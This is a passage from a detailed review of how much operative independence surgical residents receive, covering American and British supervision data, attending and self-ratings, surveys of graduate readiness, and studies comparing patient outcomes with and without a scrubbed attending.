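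Senior trainees did at least half of the operation in only two of their 42 cases when measured by distance, and in six when measured by time. Their share was largest when dividing a ligament below the lung, at about 40% on either measure, and smallest when dissecting the pulmonary artery, which can bleed catastrophically if torn, at 10% of the distance and 14% of the time. The average may understate how much a dedicated chest surgery trainee gets to do, because four of the eight senior trainees were visiting from a fellowship in acute care surgery. But experts waste less movement than learners, so the trainees' share of the distance could exaggerate how much of the work they did.

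The study covered three attendings at one hospital, and some of the researchers work for the robot's manufacturer. It had no comparison group of open or keyhole operations, so it shows that trainees did little but not that the robot was the reason. Its measurements are still more precise than any supervision code, because they give the trainee's share of each step.

Robotic surgery probably explains only a small part of the Veterans Affairs decline. Most of that decline had happened by 2011, and robotic surgery did not become the main approach to these lung operations until 2019. Amputations and open groin hernia repairs, which made up much of residents' independent work, do not involve a robot. Robotic surgery could, however, reduce autonomy further as it spreads to hernia repairs and gallbladder removals.

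### Britain

British surgical logbooks record whether the trainer was scrubbed, supervised unscrubbed, or did not supervise. In *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training*, a national study, final-year trainees recorded 91.2% of their appendix removals as unsupervised, along with 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs and 17.4% of their bowel removals. These shares are much higher than the American ones, but the comparison is difficult because British trainees spend longer in training and the Veterans Affairs figures include residents from every year. The study also reports independence at one stage of training, not a trend over calendar time.

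The closest evidence to a trend comes from neurosurgery in England, where *A quantitative approach to understanding the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that rates of supervision remained stable. The average trainee logged 132 operations in 2019–20 and 173 in 2022–23. A few years of data from one small specialty, disrupted by a pandemic, cannot show whether Britain had a long decline like the American one, but they suggest that autonomy does not inevitably fall everywhere surgeons train.

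### Since 2019, and beyond the veterans' hospitals

The main Veterans Affairs series ends in September 2019, before the pandemic led the agency's hospitals to postpone planned surgery. The number of operations in one sample then fell by almost half. The resident-primary share rose from 6.5% to 7.6% before beginning to fall back. Hospitals had more residents for each operation, and a larger proportion of operations were urgent, both of which were associated with more autonomy in the earlier data. The rise was small, but it suggests attendings will give residents somewhat more autonomy when circumstances change.

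A later series is more worrying. *Resident Participation Impact on Operative Time and Outcomes in Veterans* (2025) found that residents took part in 89.0% of voice box removals at Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2010 and 43.6% in 2021. The operation has become rare, so the yearly percentages are unstable, and the average for 2012 to 2021 was higher, at 68.3%. Still, this loss is more basic than the disappearance of unscrubbed supervision, since residents learn nothing from an operation they aren't in.

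Veterans' hospitals are also unusual, and residents do only part of their training there. About 93% of the patients in Kashner's sample were men, and attendings' pay depends less on how many operations they do than it does elsewhere, which leaves them more time to teach. Autonomy in other hospitals may therefore have started lower and may have fallen at a different rate.

Attendings were in the operating room in 91% of the cases in Kashner's sample where they did not scrub in, and elsewhere in the surgical suite in the rest. Residents therefore operated with no attending in the room in only 1.4% of the whole sample. The cases that became rarer after 2004 were mostly those in which the attending watched from inside the room without scrubbing in.

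## Ratings and surveys of readiness at graduation

Operative records show who scrubbed in but not how well the resident operated. To judge residents' skill, researchers have collected attendings' ratings straight after operations and surveyed surgeons about recent graduates in general. The ratings suggest that most graduates can do common operations safely but that many are not ready for rarer or more complex ones. In surveys, senior surgeons are more pessimistic about graduates' readiness.

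### Ratings of core operations

In 2017 Brian George presented ratings from 14 general surgery programmes, where attendings had scored 536 residents after 10,130 operations. Attendings rated residents in their last six months of training as practice-ready or better in 96% of appendix removals but only 71% of partial bowel removals, MDedge reported. The figure was 84% for the five most common of general surgery's 132 core operations combined. For the less common ones it was 74%, which George thought was probably the most important result.

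George's team also estimated how likely a typical resident would be to get a practice-ready rating from a typical attending at the end of training. The chance was 97% for a straightforward appendix removal and 92% for a difficult one. For partial bowel removal, it was 92% for a straightforward case and 82% for a complicated one. These estimates are well above the 71% in the raw ratings, presumably because they describe a resident who has finished all five years, is not unusually weak, and is not rated by an unusually harsh attending. They don't describe weaker-than-average graduates, who may also treat patients.

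Residents in their last six months had "meaningful autonomy", meaning Passive Help or Supervision Only on the Zwisch scale, in 77% of core operations. For the five most common operations, attendings chose Supervision Only just a third of the time. They therefore rated residents ready to work unsupervised much more often than they had seen them work without any advice, and such a rating is often a prediction by someone who has just been helping.

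*Surgical Trainee Performance and Alignment With Surgical Program Director Expectations* (Abbott, Krumm and colleagues, 2022) analysed 29,885 ratings from 54 programmes. A graduating resident's estimated chance of a practice-ready rating averaged 90% across the core operations but ranged from 59% to 99%. Residents were only slightly more likely to be ready for the operations that programme directors considered most important (correlation 0.22).

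Experience helps, but the number of operations a resident has done is a poor guide to readiness. *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents* (Stride, George and colleagues, 2018) estimates the number of earlier cases at which most residents achieved meaningful autonomy. The estimate was definite only for appendix removal, at 25 cases. Those for gallbladder removal (52), open groin hernia repair (42), repair of hernias in the front of the abdomen (35) and partial bowel removal (60) were less certain, or higher than many residents will reach.

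All these ratings come from attendings who know the resident and took part in the operation. Some may be reluctant to give a low score to someone they will work with the next morning. Residents also influence which operations get rated. In *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback* (Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues, 2023), residents started 59% of the ratings, and they may have picked cases that went well or cases they wanted advice on.

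### National entrustment ratings

The American Board of Surgery's entrustment ratings cover far more programmes. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) counts 134,894 assessments from 349 programmes in the first year, starting in July 2023. Slightly more than half of the assessments made on the board's own app were residents' ratings of themselves. Use was very uneven. Some programmes submitted a single assessment and one submitted 1,525, while there were 10,770 assessments for gallbladder disease and 131 for severe pancreatitis.

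Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Independence*, used the first two years of data, covering 9,966 residents in 344 programmes. They focused on 58,914 ratings of the operation itself. For each condition, they averaged each resident's ratings, leaving out residents with only one rating. They looked for the year of training in which more than half of residents averaged "indirect supervision" or better.

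| Condition | Year of training when most residents reached this level | Share of residents that year |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue infection | 2 | 57% |
| Skin tumours | 3 | 78% |
| Appendicitis | 3 | 65% |
| Breast disease | 3 | 61% |
| Abdominal wall hernia | 3 | 53% |
| Gallbladder disease | 3 | 53% |
| Colon disease | 4 | 82% |
| Groin hernia | 4 | 81% |
| Thyroid and parathyroid disease | 4 | 67% |
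| Renal replacement therapy (dialysis) | 4 | 57% |

As one would hope, residents are trusted with simpler operations first, and most are trusted with common ones before their final year. But these shares cannot be compared with George's, because "indirect supervision" is one level below practice ready. Some are also based on few residents, such as the thyroid figure, which comes from about 120.

The share for colon disease rose from below half in the third year to 82% in the fourth. Residents may learn bowel surgery quickly once they start doing a lot of it. But attendings know which year a resident is in, and may trust a fourth-year resident more than a third-year resident who performs equally well.

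### Complex operations

Ratings are much lower for operations that general surgeons do less often. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, examined 1,694 evaluations of fifth-year residents at 95 programmes between 2015 and 2025. The evaluations covered foregut operations (here, on the gullet and the top of the stomach) and bariatric operations (for obesity). Attendings rated the resident competent (practice-ready or better) in 35.8% of evaluations. Residents rated themselves competent in 20.6%, although the paper's counts imply about 23%.

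| Operation | Competent, by attendings' ratings | Competent, by residents' ratings | Meaningful autonomy, by attendings' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeve gastrectomy (removing part of the stomach) | 49% | 34% | 60% |
| Fundoplication (for acid reflux) | 47% | 19% | 55% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 30% | 16% | 36% |
| Gastric bypass | 27% | 11% | 35% |
| Heller myotomy (for a gullet that will not relax) | 17% | 0% | 26% |

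None of these operations is among the board's core entrustable activities, and hospitals often require a fellowship before a surgeon can do bariatric work. The ratings also came from throughout the final year, so some residents still had months to improve. The results therefore do not mean that two-thirds of new surgeons are unfit to practise. They matter more for foregut surgery, where the route to further training is less clear, and for rural surgeons who go straight into practice.

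The data have some weaknesses. Half of the residents had two evaluations or fewer, and some programmes may ask for more evaluations of residents who are struggling. Dann and colleagues could not tell whether this made the results look better or worse. The app also lists three-quarters of the foregut operations as open and none as robotic. Surgeons now usually do these operations through small incisions, so at least some of those entries are probably wrong.

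Cancer operations show a similar pattern. Underwood, Balch and colleagues, in *Resident and Fellow Performance and Supervision in Surgical Oncology Procedures*, studied 4,907 operations by fourth- and fifth-year residents and 425 by fellows. Residents performed at a practice-ready level in 38% of breast and soft tissue operations, 22% of operations on the thyroid and other glands, and 10% of those on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Fellows did better in all three groups (48%, 41% and 40%). The American College of Surgeons' *Study Examines Level of Trainee Preparedness for Independent Surgical Practice* (2024) questioned whether the chosen operations were core ones, since the liver and bile duct group left out gallbladder removal, and whether the programmes had enough of these cases for all their trainees.

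### Practice-ready residents who still get help

Underwood and colleagues also measured how much supervision trainees received when their performance was practice-ready. Attendings reported Supervision Only in 21% of these cases for residents and 25% for fellows, while trainees reported it in 17% and 18%. If attendings withheld autonomy only because residents were not good enough, these percentages should be much higher.

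However, attendings rate a resident after the operation but decide how much to help before knowing how it will go. Some of these residents may have done better than their attendings expected. Underwood's figures also leave out Passive Help, in which the resident already leads and the attending assists, so a capable resident whose attending held the camera and made occasional suggestions would count as over-supervised. That seems too strict for a difficult cancer operation.

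Attendings seem to give residents less autonomy than they themselves think appropriate. The American College of Surgeons' *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* describes a study in which Meyerson and colleagues asked 30 attendings and 33 residents how much independence senior trainees should have in six common operations. For five of the six, both groups chose a level between Passive Help and Supervision Only. Senior residents had that much autonomy in only 44% of the actual operations the researchers examined.

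### Differences by gender

Male and female residents may also receive different amounts of autonomy for the same performance. Filiberto and colleagues studied 2,683 operations in which attendings had rated the resident and dictated feedback. Attendings reported almost equal autonomy, with Supervision Only in 12.5% of women's operations and 11.5% of men's. But they described men as "inexperienced with procedure" in 17.5% of operations and women in 12.1%. When the researchers subtracted the performance score from the autonomy score, men had more autonomy relative to their performance. The difference remained after they excluded the hardest third of cases.

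The difference could mean that women have to perform better to get the same independence, or that attendings rated women's performance more generously. The second explanation fits with the attendings' dictated feedback, which was more positive for women. The difference was not statistically significant at any single level of performance, and the sample included only the small share of ratings that came with a dictation.

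Other studies reached different conclusions. Filiberto and colleagues cite three in which women received less autonomy than men. In one of these, a study of chest surgery trainees, men reported meaningful autonomy in almost twice as many cases as women did, but the attendings' accounts differed significantly from the trainees'. Two studies that put an observer in the operating room found no difference between men and women, perhaps because attendings take more care to be fair when they know someone is watching. In an early study of entrustment ratings, attendings rated men and women alike, while women rated themselves lower.

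### The survey of fellowship directors

Many claims that graduates are unprepared rely on a survey by Mattar, Alseidi and colleagues (2013), *General surgery residency inadequately prepares trainees for fellowship*. They wrote to the directors of 145 fellowship programmes in keyhole, bariatric, bowel, liver and chest surgery, and 91 (63%) replied. Of those, 21% felt that new fellows arrived unprepared for the operating room, and 30% felt that new fellows could not remove a gallbladder independently. More than half (56%) said that fellows could not suture with keyhole instruments, and 24% said that fellows did not recognise early signs of complications.

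According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Study suggests many general surgery residency graduates unprepared for fellowship*, 33.7% of directors agreed that new fellows could operate unsupervised for 30 minutes of a major procedure, and 42.7% disagreed. The remaining quarter or so must have been neutral, and the figure of 66% who considered new fellows unable to do this includes them.

Later articles often misquote the survey. *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* gives the 66% as a share of fellows, but the percentages are shares of directors, whose answers could not show how many of their fellows fell short. Lazar and colleagues combine two questions when they write that 43% of directors doubted fellows could complete 30 minutes of "a basic operation such as a laparoscopic cholecystectomy". The 30-minute question was about a major procedure, and a separate question covered laparoscopic cholecystectomy.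 MDedge's *Surgical fellowship directors* reverses the suturing result, reporting that 56% of fellows *could* do it.

The directors also relied on memory, because they received the survey in April and May 2012 and had to describe fellows as they were the previous July. The fellows had improved markedly after most of a year of the directors' teaching, which may have made their early performance seem worse. Directors also compare new fellows with what the specialty needs. This may be why only 21% called them unprepared for the operating room, although far more doubted that they could manage half an hour of a major operation alone.

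### Younger and older surgeons

Younger surgeons rate their own training much more favorably than older surgeons rate the training of residents. *Are General Surgery Residents Ready to Practice?* (Napolitano, Savarise and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of members of the American College of Surgeons. Among surgeons aged 45 or younger, 94% said their training had been adequate and 91% said they had been prepared to become attendings. Among older surgeons, 59% thought training was adequate and 53% thought it prepared residents for the role.

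Later writers have misreported these figures too, in ways that make graduates look worse. *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* states that 59% of older surgeons considered training *inadequate*. Lazar and colleagues write that older surgeons considered more than 50% of their younger colleagues unprepared. In fact, 53% of the older surgeons in the survey thought that residents were adequately prepared.

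Only about 10% of each group answered, so the survey may mostly reflect people with strong feelings on the subject. The younger surgeons were looking back from established careers, and those who had struggled or left surgery were less likely to be in the sample. Some of the younger surgeons were probably old enough to have trained before the 80-hour week. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changes in training, but it suggests that graduates don't share senior surgeons' low opinion of them.

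Memories of past training can be too favourable, and one surgeon's account suggests that residents with more independence did not always feel prepared. On the podcast Behind the Knife's *Journal Review in Surgical Education*, the bowel surgeon Tracy Hull describes training in the 1980s with "an exceptional amount of autonomy". At the veterans' hospital, the attending was often in an office next door. When a patient bled from the front of the sacrum, she telephoned for thumbtacks from the noticeboard, had them sterilised and used them to stop the bleeding before the attending arrived. After residency and a fellowship, she still did not feel ready, so she took a further year of supported practice, which she regards as the time she "really became a surgeon".

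### Confidence and skill

Current residents are less confident than Napolitano's younger surgeons were in retrospect. In *Looking Beyond the Numbers*, Jensen, Anand and colleagues used a survey attached to the 2020 in-training examination that asked final-year residents to rate their ability to do ten common operations without an attending's help. Only 7.7% of 1,145 graduating residents were confident in all ten.

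That number is low partly because the researchers counted residents as confident only if they chose "definitely able to", the top of five options. A resident who chose "most likely able to" for even one of the ten operations did not qualify. The list also included opening the chest after an injury, which the average graduate had done about three times. For individual operations, the share of residents who were confident ranged from 90% for appendix removal and 84% for gallbladder removal to 26% for removing the right side of the colon and 20% for thyroid removal.

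Jensen and colleagues then compared residents' confidence in each operation with ratings from the SIMPL app. Residents were more confident in operations that they more often did at the Supervision Only level (correlation 0.84). The correlation with the average number of cases was weaker, at 0.61, and not statistically significant. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the quality of operating experience deserves as much attention as the quantity.

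The comparison is between ten operations, not individual residents, so it does not show that a resident given more independence becomes more confident. Harder operations would make residents less confident and attendings less willing to give them independence, even if neither affected the other. Some of the data are also sparse. Residents had rated only ten chest openings on the app, and just one was independent. Case numbers were available for only seven operations, so it is difficult to say that independence matters more than practice.

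Although 84% of graduates were sure they could remove a gallbladder alone, residents reported doing so independently in only 33% of cases. The cases came from all five years of training, including the early ones when nobody expects independence, but the gap still suggests that residents can become confident without often operating at the lowest level of supervision.

Residents with low confidence may still be skilled. In Dann's data, residents rated themselves lower than their attendings did for every operation. The residents may have underrated themselves, or the attendings may have been too generous, and the ratings alone don't show which. A better test is whether either group's ratings predict complications once the residents are in practice.

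### Fellowship as remedial training

Most graduates seek more training, as one would expect if they were not ready. When he presented his survey, Mattar argued that many fellows were making up for the shortcomings of residency instead of building on it, and that they had to learn basic skills before they could benefit from advanced ones.

Graduates give a more mixed picture. Lazar and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the younger surgeons in the American College of Surgeons survey had done a fellowship, and 20% of those, or about one in eight of the whole group, said that feeling unprepared was part of the reason. In *Early subspecialization and perceived competence in surgical training*, a survey of residents in all five years, 80% planned a fellowship. When asked whether five years of residency fully prepared them for general surgery, 38% answered "no" or "unsure". That share fell with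 each year of training.

*The reality of general surgery training* reports that 77% of British general surgery trainees do a fellowship, almost the same as the 80% usually given for the United States, and infers that most trainees in both countries feel they need more training before they practise alone. Specialisation explains the similar figures better, since a surgeon who wants to do cancer or bariatric work needs a fellowship however good the residency was. British trainees spend longer in training and record far more unsupervised operations than American residents, so fewer of them should need a fellowship if lost autonomy were the main reason for doing one.

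At George's presentation, the London surgeon Ara Darzi asked whether residency should last six years or fellowships should become compulsory. George hoped not, because longer training would reduce the supply of surgeons. He thought the 20,000 hours of residency should be enough.

### Are graduates less capable than before?

Ratings and surveys can show that some graduates are not ready, but showing that graduates are *less* capable than before requires results from earlier graduates. 2 Minute Medicine pointed out that Mattar's survey had no earlier results. George's ratings began in 2015 and the national entrustment ratings in 2023. In Kashner's Veterans Affairs data, nearly two-thirds of the fall in operations without a scrubbed attending had happened by 2011, so even a perfect record of ratings from 2015 onwards would miss most of the change.

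The closest thing to an earlier baseline is a 1998 survey of final-year residents in eight specialties, including general surgery. The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the survey, reported that residents felt well trained to treat most common clinical problems but less prepared to treat some groups of patients, such as those with substance abuse problems. The survey did not measure operating skill, but it shows that residents who trained before the 80-hour week also reported gaps in their training.

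Even if graduates have become less capable, that could partly explain why residents get little autonomy. When researchers have asked attendings what decides how much they hand over, the resident's observed skill has been one of the most important factors. When an attending takes over from a struggling resident, the resident gets low ratings for both performance and autonomy in that case. The two ratings would therefore be correlated even if residents learned nothing from autonomy.

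Skill explains only part of how much autonomy residents get. *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* reports that, in 63 operations, attendings trusted residents most when both had the same attitude to risk. In Dann's data, differences between programmes accounted for about a third of the variation in autonomy and more than a quarter of the variation in competence. A weak resident at a permissive programme may therefore get more independence than a strong one elsewhere. Researchers could use these differences to test whether residents from permissive programmes become better surgeons than equally able residents from cautious ones. This would be stronger evidence than comparing residents whom the same attendings trust to different degrees.

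## Patient outcomes when residents operate without a scrubbed attending

Most studies have found little or no difference in deaths and complications between patients whose attending scrubs in and those whose attending does not. But attendings choose when to scrub in, so researchers have had trouble finding similar patients to compare.

### Taking part and operating independently

Many of the studies that surgeons cite in favour of autonomy compare operations with and without a resident. An attending was usually at the table in both, so these studies can show whether teaching harms patients, but not whether patients are safe when the attending doesn't scrub.

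Kempen, van der Ende and colleagues (2025), in *Association of resident training with complication risk in total hip and knee arthroplasty*, reviewed 29 studies of this kind. Complications were about as common with a resident as without one (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.19). Deep infections were more common with a resident, at 0.7% of operations compared with 0.3% (pooled risk ratio 1.55, interval 1.09 to 2.20). Kempen and colleagues suspect that teaching prolongs the operation, which raises the risk of infection. The patients may also have differed, since large teaching hospitals tend to treat more complicated cases.

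*Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents* reports a similar increase in operating time, about 13 minutes, when supervised residents did planned gallbladder removals. There was no increase in major complications or bile duct injuries, but bile duct injuries are so rare that only a very large study could detect a modest increase.

### Matching operations in the Veterans Affairs records

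In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) compared deaths and complications at different levels of resident independence across 1,319,020 operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2004 to 2019. Residents operated without a scrubbed attending in 138,750 of these operations, attendings operated without a resident in 308,724, and the two scrubbed together in 871,546.

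A direct comparison of these groups would be misleading, because a hernia repair is safer than a bowel removal whoever does it. Oliver and colleagues therefore used propensity matching. For every operation, they estimated the probability that it would be a resident-primary case, called the propensity score. They based this on the procedure, the year, whether it was an emergency, whether the patient was staying in hospital, and the patient's age, sex, race, other illnesses, general health and ability to manage daily life. They then paired each resident-primary operation with a comparison-group operation that had nearly the same score, dropped any operation without a match, and compared outcomes over the next 30 days. The two patients in a pair can still differ, but the two groups should be alike on average in every factor used to estimate the score.

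| Resident-primary cases compared with | Matched pairs | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) | Odds ratio for complications (95% interval) | Median operating time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending without a resident | 101,130 | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) | 1.01 (0.97–1.05) | 80 minutes, against 70 |
| Resident and attending scrubbed together | 137,749 | 1.03 (0.97–1.11) | 0.97 (0.95–1.00) | 71 minutes, against 73 |

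An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The intervals for death are narrow enough to make a difference of much more than 12% unlikely. Residents took ten minutes longer than attendings operating alone, but slightly less time than residents and attendings working together. The residents' median time differs between the rows because more than a quarter of their operations had no suitable match among those attendings did alone and were left out of the first comparison.

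Kunac and colleagues found much the same in the most common general and vascular operations, where the resident-primary share fell from 15% to 5%. After they adjusted for the patient, type of operation and year, death rates did not differ by level of supervision. Complications were higher when resident and attending scrubbed together, but not when the resident operated with the attending unscrubbed. According to OR Manager's summary, Tonelli and colleagues compared 11,181 core general surgery operations without a scrubbed attending to 98,526 with one, all from 2005 to 2021. Complication rates were 7% and death rates 1% in both groups. But according to Kashner and colleagues, Tonelli's regression analysis linked unscrubbed attendings to a higher risk of complications, and the difference disappeared only with matching.

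All three studies use the same database, so they are closer to one finding than to three. The 30-day follow-up is too short to show whether a hernia comes back, and hernia repairs made up more than half of the common resident-primary cases in general surgery. The supervision code is also a problem because, in Kashner's account, it counts an attending as scrubbed if she scrubs in at any point in the operation. If a resident gets into trouble and the attending scrubs in to help, the case and its complications are therefore not counted in the resident-primary group.

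### Operating with no consultant in the room

Attendings were usually in the room during the Veterans Affairs operations, even when they had not scrubbed in. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026), a British study, also included operations that residents did with no consultant in the operating theatre. It followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. Residents did 8,309 of the operations with a consultant in the theatre, scrubbed or not, and 3,056 without one.

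| Outcome within four months | No consultant in theatre | Consultant in theatre | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 11.5% | 12.9% | 1.01 (0.88–1.16) |
| Another operation | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.61 (0.44–0.84) |
| Blood transfusion | 8.9% | 8.0% | 1.07 (0.92–1.25) |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.8% | 5.0% | 0.42 (0.30–0.57) |
| Chest infection | 6.7% | 11.2% | 0.73 (0.62–0.86) |
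| Heart attack | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.55 (0.31–0.98) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. Here, a value below 1 favours the residents working without a consultant. Their patients had the same death rate and practically the same quality of life as the comparison group, and they had fewer of several complications.

The better results without supervision probably reflect differences between the patients, since a consultant's absence could hardly halve the risk of kidney injury. Before surgery, 9.3% of the supervised group had kidney failure, against 6.1% of the unsupervised group, and more of the supervised group had a condition that was a constant threat to life. Goh and colleagues adjusted for known risks, but they acknowledge that selection probably explains part of the pattern. Missing data may also contribute, because the analysis used only complete records,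 and the type of operation was missing for 13.9% of supervised cases and 0.2% of unsupervised ones.

The ratio of 1.01 for death does not rule out a higher death rate. One in eight of these patients died, so the upper end of the interval would mean about two more deaths per 100 patients. The study also cannot show whether training has declined, because it had no earlier group of residents for comparison, although Goh and colleagues write that their observations "refute" concerns about such a decline.

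Residents' patients received more transfusions than consultants' patients, whether or not a consultant was in the theatre. With no consultant there, the hazard ratio for transfusion was 1.54 (1.33 to 1.80) compared with consultants' patients. Residents' patients may lose more blood, or residents may transfuse more readily, but supervision did not appear to change the difference.

### When the senior surgeon steps in

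Two smaller studies from 2026 took opposite approaches to classifying operations that needed rescue. In *Resident autonomy in orthopedic trauma*, Balziano, Nesher and colleagues (2026) studied operations at a large Israeli trauma centre to fix broken thigh bones with a metal nail inside the bone. Residents in their fourth year or later could start without an attending present once they had gone over the plan with one. If they then called an attending in, the researchers still counted the case as the resident's. Residents called one in for three cases, although telephone advice usually went unrecorded.

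Among 75 matched pairs, residents took a median of 120 minutes and attendings took 91. Surgical complications occurred in 12% of residents' cases and 20% of attendings' cases, and a further operation was needed in 20.0% of residents' cases and 18.7% of attendings'. None of the differences in complications or further operations was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference. Based on these counts, the residents' true rate of further operations could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower than the attendings' to 14 points higher.

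*Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of heart operations at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge. Residents there usually don't operate without a scrubbed consultant until their last months of training, typically after at least six years and more than 150 supervised cases as main surgeon. They completed 803 operations this way. Six of these patients (0.7%) died in hospital, compared with 12 (1.5%) of 803 matched patients operated on by consultants. The odds ratio was 0.50, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.33, and survival over the following years was similar.

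Residents started 917 operations on their own. In 114 of these, or one in eight, a consultant scrubbed in partway through because of a complication or to keep the operation moving. Kumar and colleagues left these 114 out of the comparison and do not report how the patients fared. Eight deaths among them would have brought the residents' death rate up to the consultants' 1.5%. The comparison therefore covers only operations that went well enough for residents to finish without a consultant scrubbing in, but a hospital deciding whether to let residents start operations on their own needs to know the outcomes of all 917.

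The matching was also incomplete. Consultants did more operations on several valves at once (5.0% against 1.7%) and more that combined a bypass with valve surgery. The researchers compared emergencies separately, but 20 pairs were too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### What equal outcomes can show

*Selected procedures may be performed by surgical residents alone*, HealthDay's 2022 report on Oliver's study, limits the finding to "appropriately selected cases".

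Suppose a hospital does 1,000 gallbladder removals that look alike in its records. The attendings know from scans and experience that 600 will be straightforward and 400 difficult. Complications follow 2% of the straightforward operations and 6% of the difficult ones when the attending scrubs in, and both rates double, to 4% and 12%, when the attending doesn't. The attendings stay unscrubbed for 200 of the straightforward cases and scrub in for the other 800.

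The residents' 200 patients have eight complications, a rate of 4%. The other 800 patients have 32, also 4%, with eight from 400 straightforward operations and 24 from 400 difficult ones. A researcher with only the hospital's records would find no difference in complication rates and might recommend more autonomy. But if the attendings then stood back in the 400 difficult cases too, complications there would rise from 24 to 48.

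The equal rates show that the attendings chose cases well enough to keep the residents' patients as safe as everyone else's. Even so, the residents' 200 patients had eight complications, when they would have had four with a scrubbed attending. If the attending's absence had made no difference in straightforward cases, the residents' complication rate would have been 2%, and they would have looked better than the attendings, as the unsupervised residents did in the hip-fracture study.

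Similarly, if an attending stands back only for the two best chief residents, the outcomes don't show how the other chiefs would do. None of the Veterans Affairs matching variables measured the resident's skill or the difficulty of the patient's anatomy.

The American College of Surgeons (2021) thought it likely that studies of trainees suffer from selection bias, because attendings give trainees less challenging cases. Even so, Oliver and colleagues concluded that "efforts to increase autonomy are both safe and needed". Their data support keeping the existing amount of autonomy better than increasing it.

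### Were the residents' patients sicker?

In Kunac and colleagues' sample, resident-primary patients were generally in worse health than the others, and their operations were more often emergencies. This is evidence against the claim that attendings give residents the easy cases.

This is a fair reply to the simplest form of the objection, but a patient in poor health doesn't always need a difficult operation. For example, many of the resident-primary cases were leg amputations. These patients are often very ill, but the operation is more routine than many that attendings keep for themselves. Kunac and colleagues adjusted for the type of operation in comparing outcomes, but not for how hard each one was or who the resident was.

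The pattern also does not hold across surgery as a whole. In another analysis of the Veterans Affairs database, covering 1,346,461 operations on services with residents, patients in resident-primary cases tended to be younger and healthier and to have simpler operations. In Kashner's sample, which left out emergencies, the average complexity score was 13.6 without a scrubbed attending and 19.0 with one.

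Studying a change of policy protects against selection better than statistical adjustment does, because attendings no longer decide case by case whether a resident operates alone. KevinMD (2017) describes a study of more than 1,600 appendix removals at a hospital that let residents operate without direct supervision until 2012 and then required an attending at every operation. Residents had done 548 of the earlier operations alone. Skeptical Scalpel (2017), in *Can surgical residents please have some autonomy?*, reports that early and late complications did not differ significantly between residents and senior surgeons. The senior surgeons were about nine minutes faster, perhaps partly because they used staplers more often.

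Other changes at the hospital could have affected the comparison, and attendings could still choose cases before 2012. Appendix removal is also the operation residents are most likely to be ready for. The study is good evidence that residents can safely remove an appendix without an attending, but it has little bearing on bowel or chest surgery.

### If scrubbed attendings had stood back

Matching each resident-primary case with a similar supervised one estimates how the resident-primary patients would have fared if their attendings had scrubbed in. Kashner and colleagues point out that a programme considering more autonomy for residents needs to estimate instead how the supervised patients would have fared if their attendings had not scrubbed in.

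To answer this, they fitted a statistical model to all of the operations. After allowing for the patient's health, the complexity of the operation, the resident's year of training and the hospital, the model estimated how outcomes differed when an attending scrubbed. They could not use matching because their sample had 733,997 operations with a scrubbed attending and only 128,428 without.

For every 1,000 patients whose attending scrubbed in, the model predicts about two more deaths within 30 days if the attending had not, on top of the 14.5 that occurred (interval almost 0 to 4.3). It also predicts 6.5 more patients with complications and 10.9 more readmissions. Kashner and colleagues extrapolate from the difference in deaths to estimate that attendings averted 13,700 deaths over 15 years by scrubbing in (interval 270 to 28,800). That total compares actual practice with a system nobody proposes,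 in which no attending ever scrubs in with a resident.

The estimate depends heavily on how the model adjusts for case difficulty. Before adjustment, deaths were less common when the attending was unscrubbed (1.2% against 1.5%), and the apparent harm emerges only after accounting for those cases being easier. The researchers tested for hidden differences between the groups and found no sign of any, but they acknowledge that these tests cannot rule them out.

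Results by specialty also raise doubts. Without a scrubbed attending, the estimated odds of death were 76% higher in chest surgery, 56% higher in vascular surgery and 38% higher in orthopaedics. In urology, the odds were 26% higher *with* a scrubbed attending. Urologists may scrub in for cases that are harder in ways the model did not adjust for, which is a likelier explanation than that their scrubbing in harms patients. If attendings in other specialties do the same, the model underestimates how much they protect patients.

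General surgery showed no clear difference in deaths, and the estimate slightly favored operating without a scrubbed attending. The study therefore supports caution about expanding residents' autonomy in chest and vascular operations, where they already have little. It offers much less support for having an attending scrub in to every hernia repair.

### Falling autonomy and improving outcomes

In Kashner's sample from Veterans Affairs hospitals, the adjusted odds that an attending scrubbed in rose by about 5% a year, while deaths fell by about 7% a year. One could read these trends as evidence that closer supervision was saving lives.

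Among the 1,346,461 operations analysed, outcomes also improved in resident-primary cases, where the attending did not scrub in. These cases fell from 14.0% of the total in 2004–2008 to 10.0% in 2009–2013 and 7.8% in 2014–2019. Within them, the adjusted odds of death fell by 29% from the first period to the second and by another 18% from the second to the third. Complications fell by similar amounts.

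Outcomes improved among patients whose attendings did not scrub, so more scrubbing cannot explain that improvement. Attendings also did not seem to be giving residents lower-risk patients over time. The median age in resident-primary cases rose from 60 to 66, more of the patients had severe illnesses, and the operations were about as complex as before. There is also no sign in the results that residents became more dangerous as they got less practice operating independently, although attendings may have become more selective about which residents they trusted.

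Even if Kashner's estimate is right, supervision could account for only a small part of the improvement. The share of operations with a scrubbed attending rose by about 6 percentage points between the first period and the last. If scrubbing in prevents about one death in eight, that increase would have reduced overall deaths by less than 1%, but the odds of death in resident-primary cases fell by about 40%.

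## How graduates perform once they practise alone

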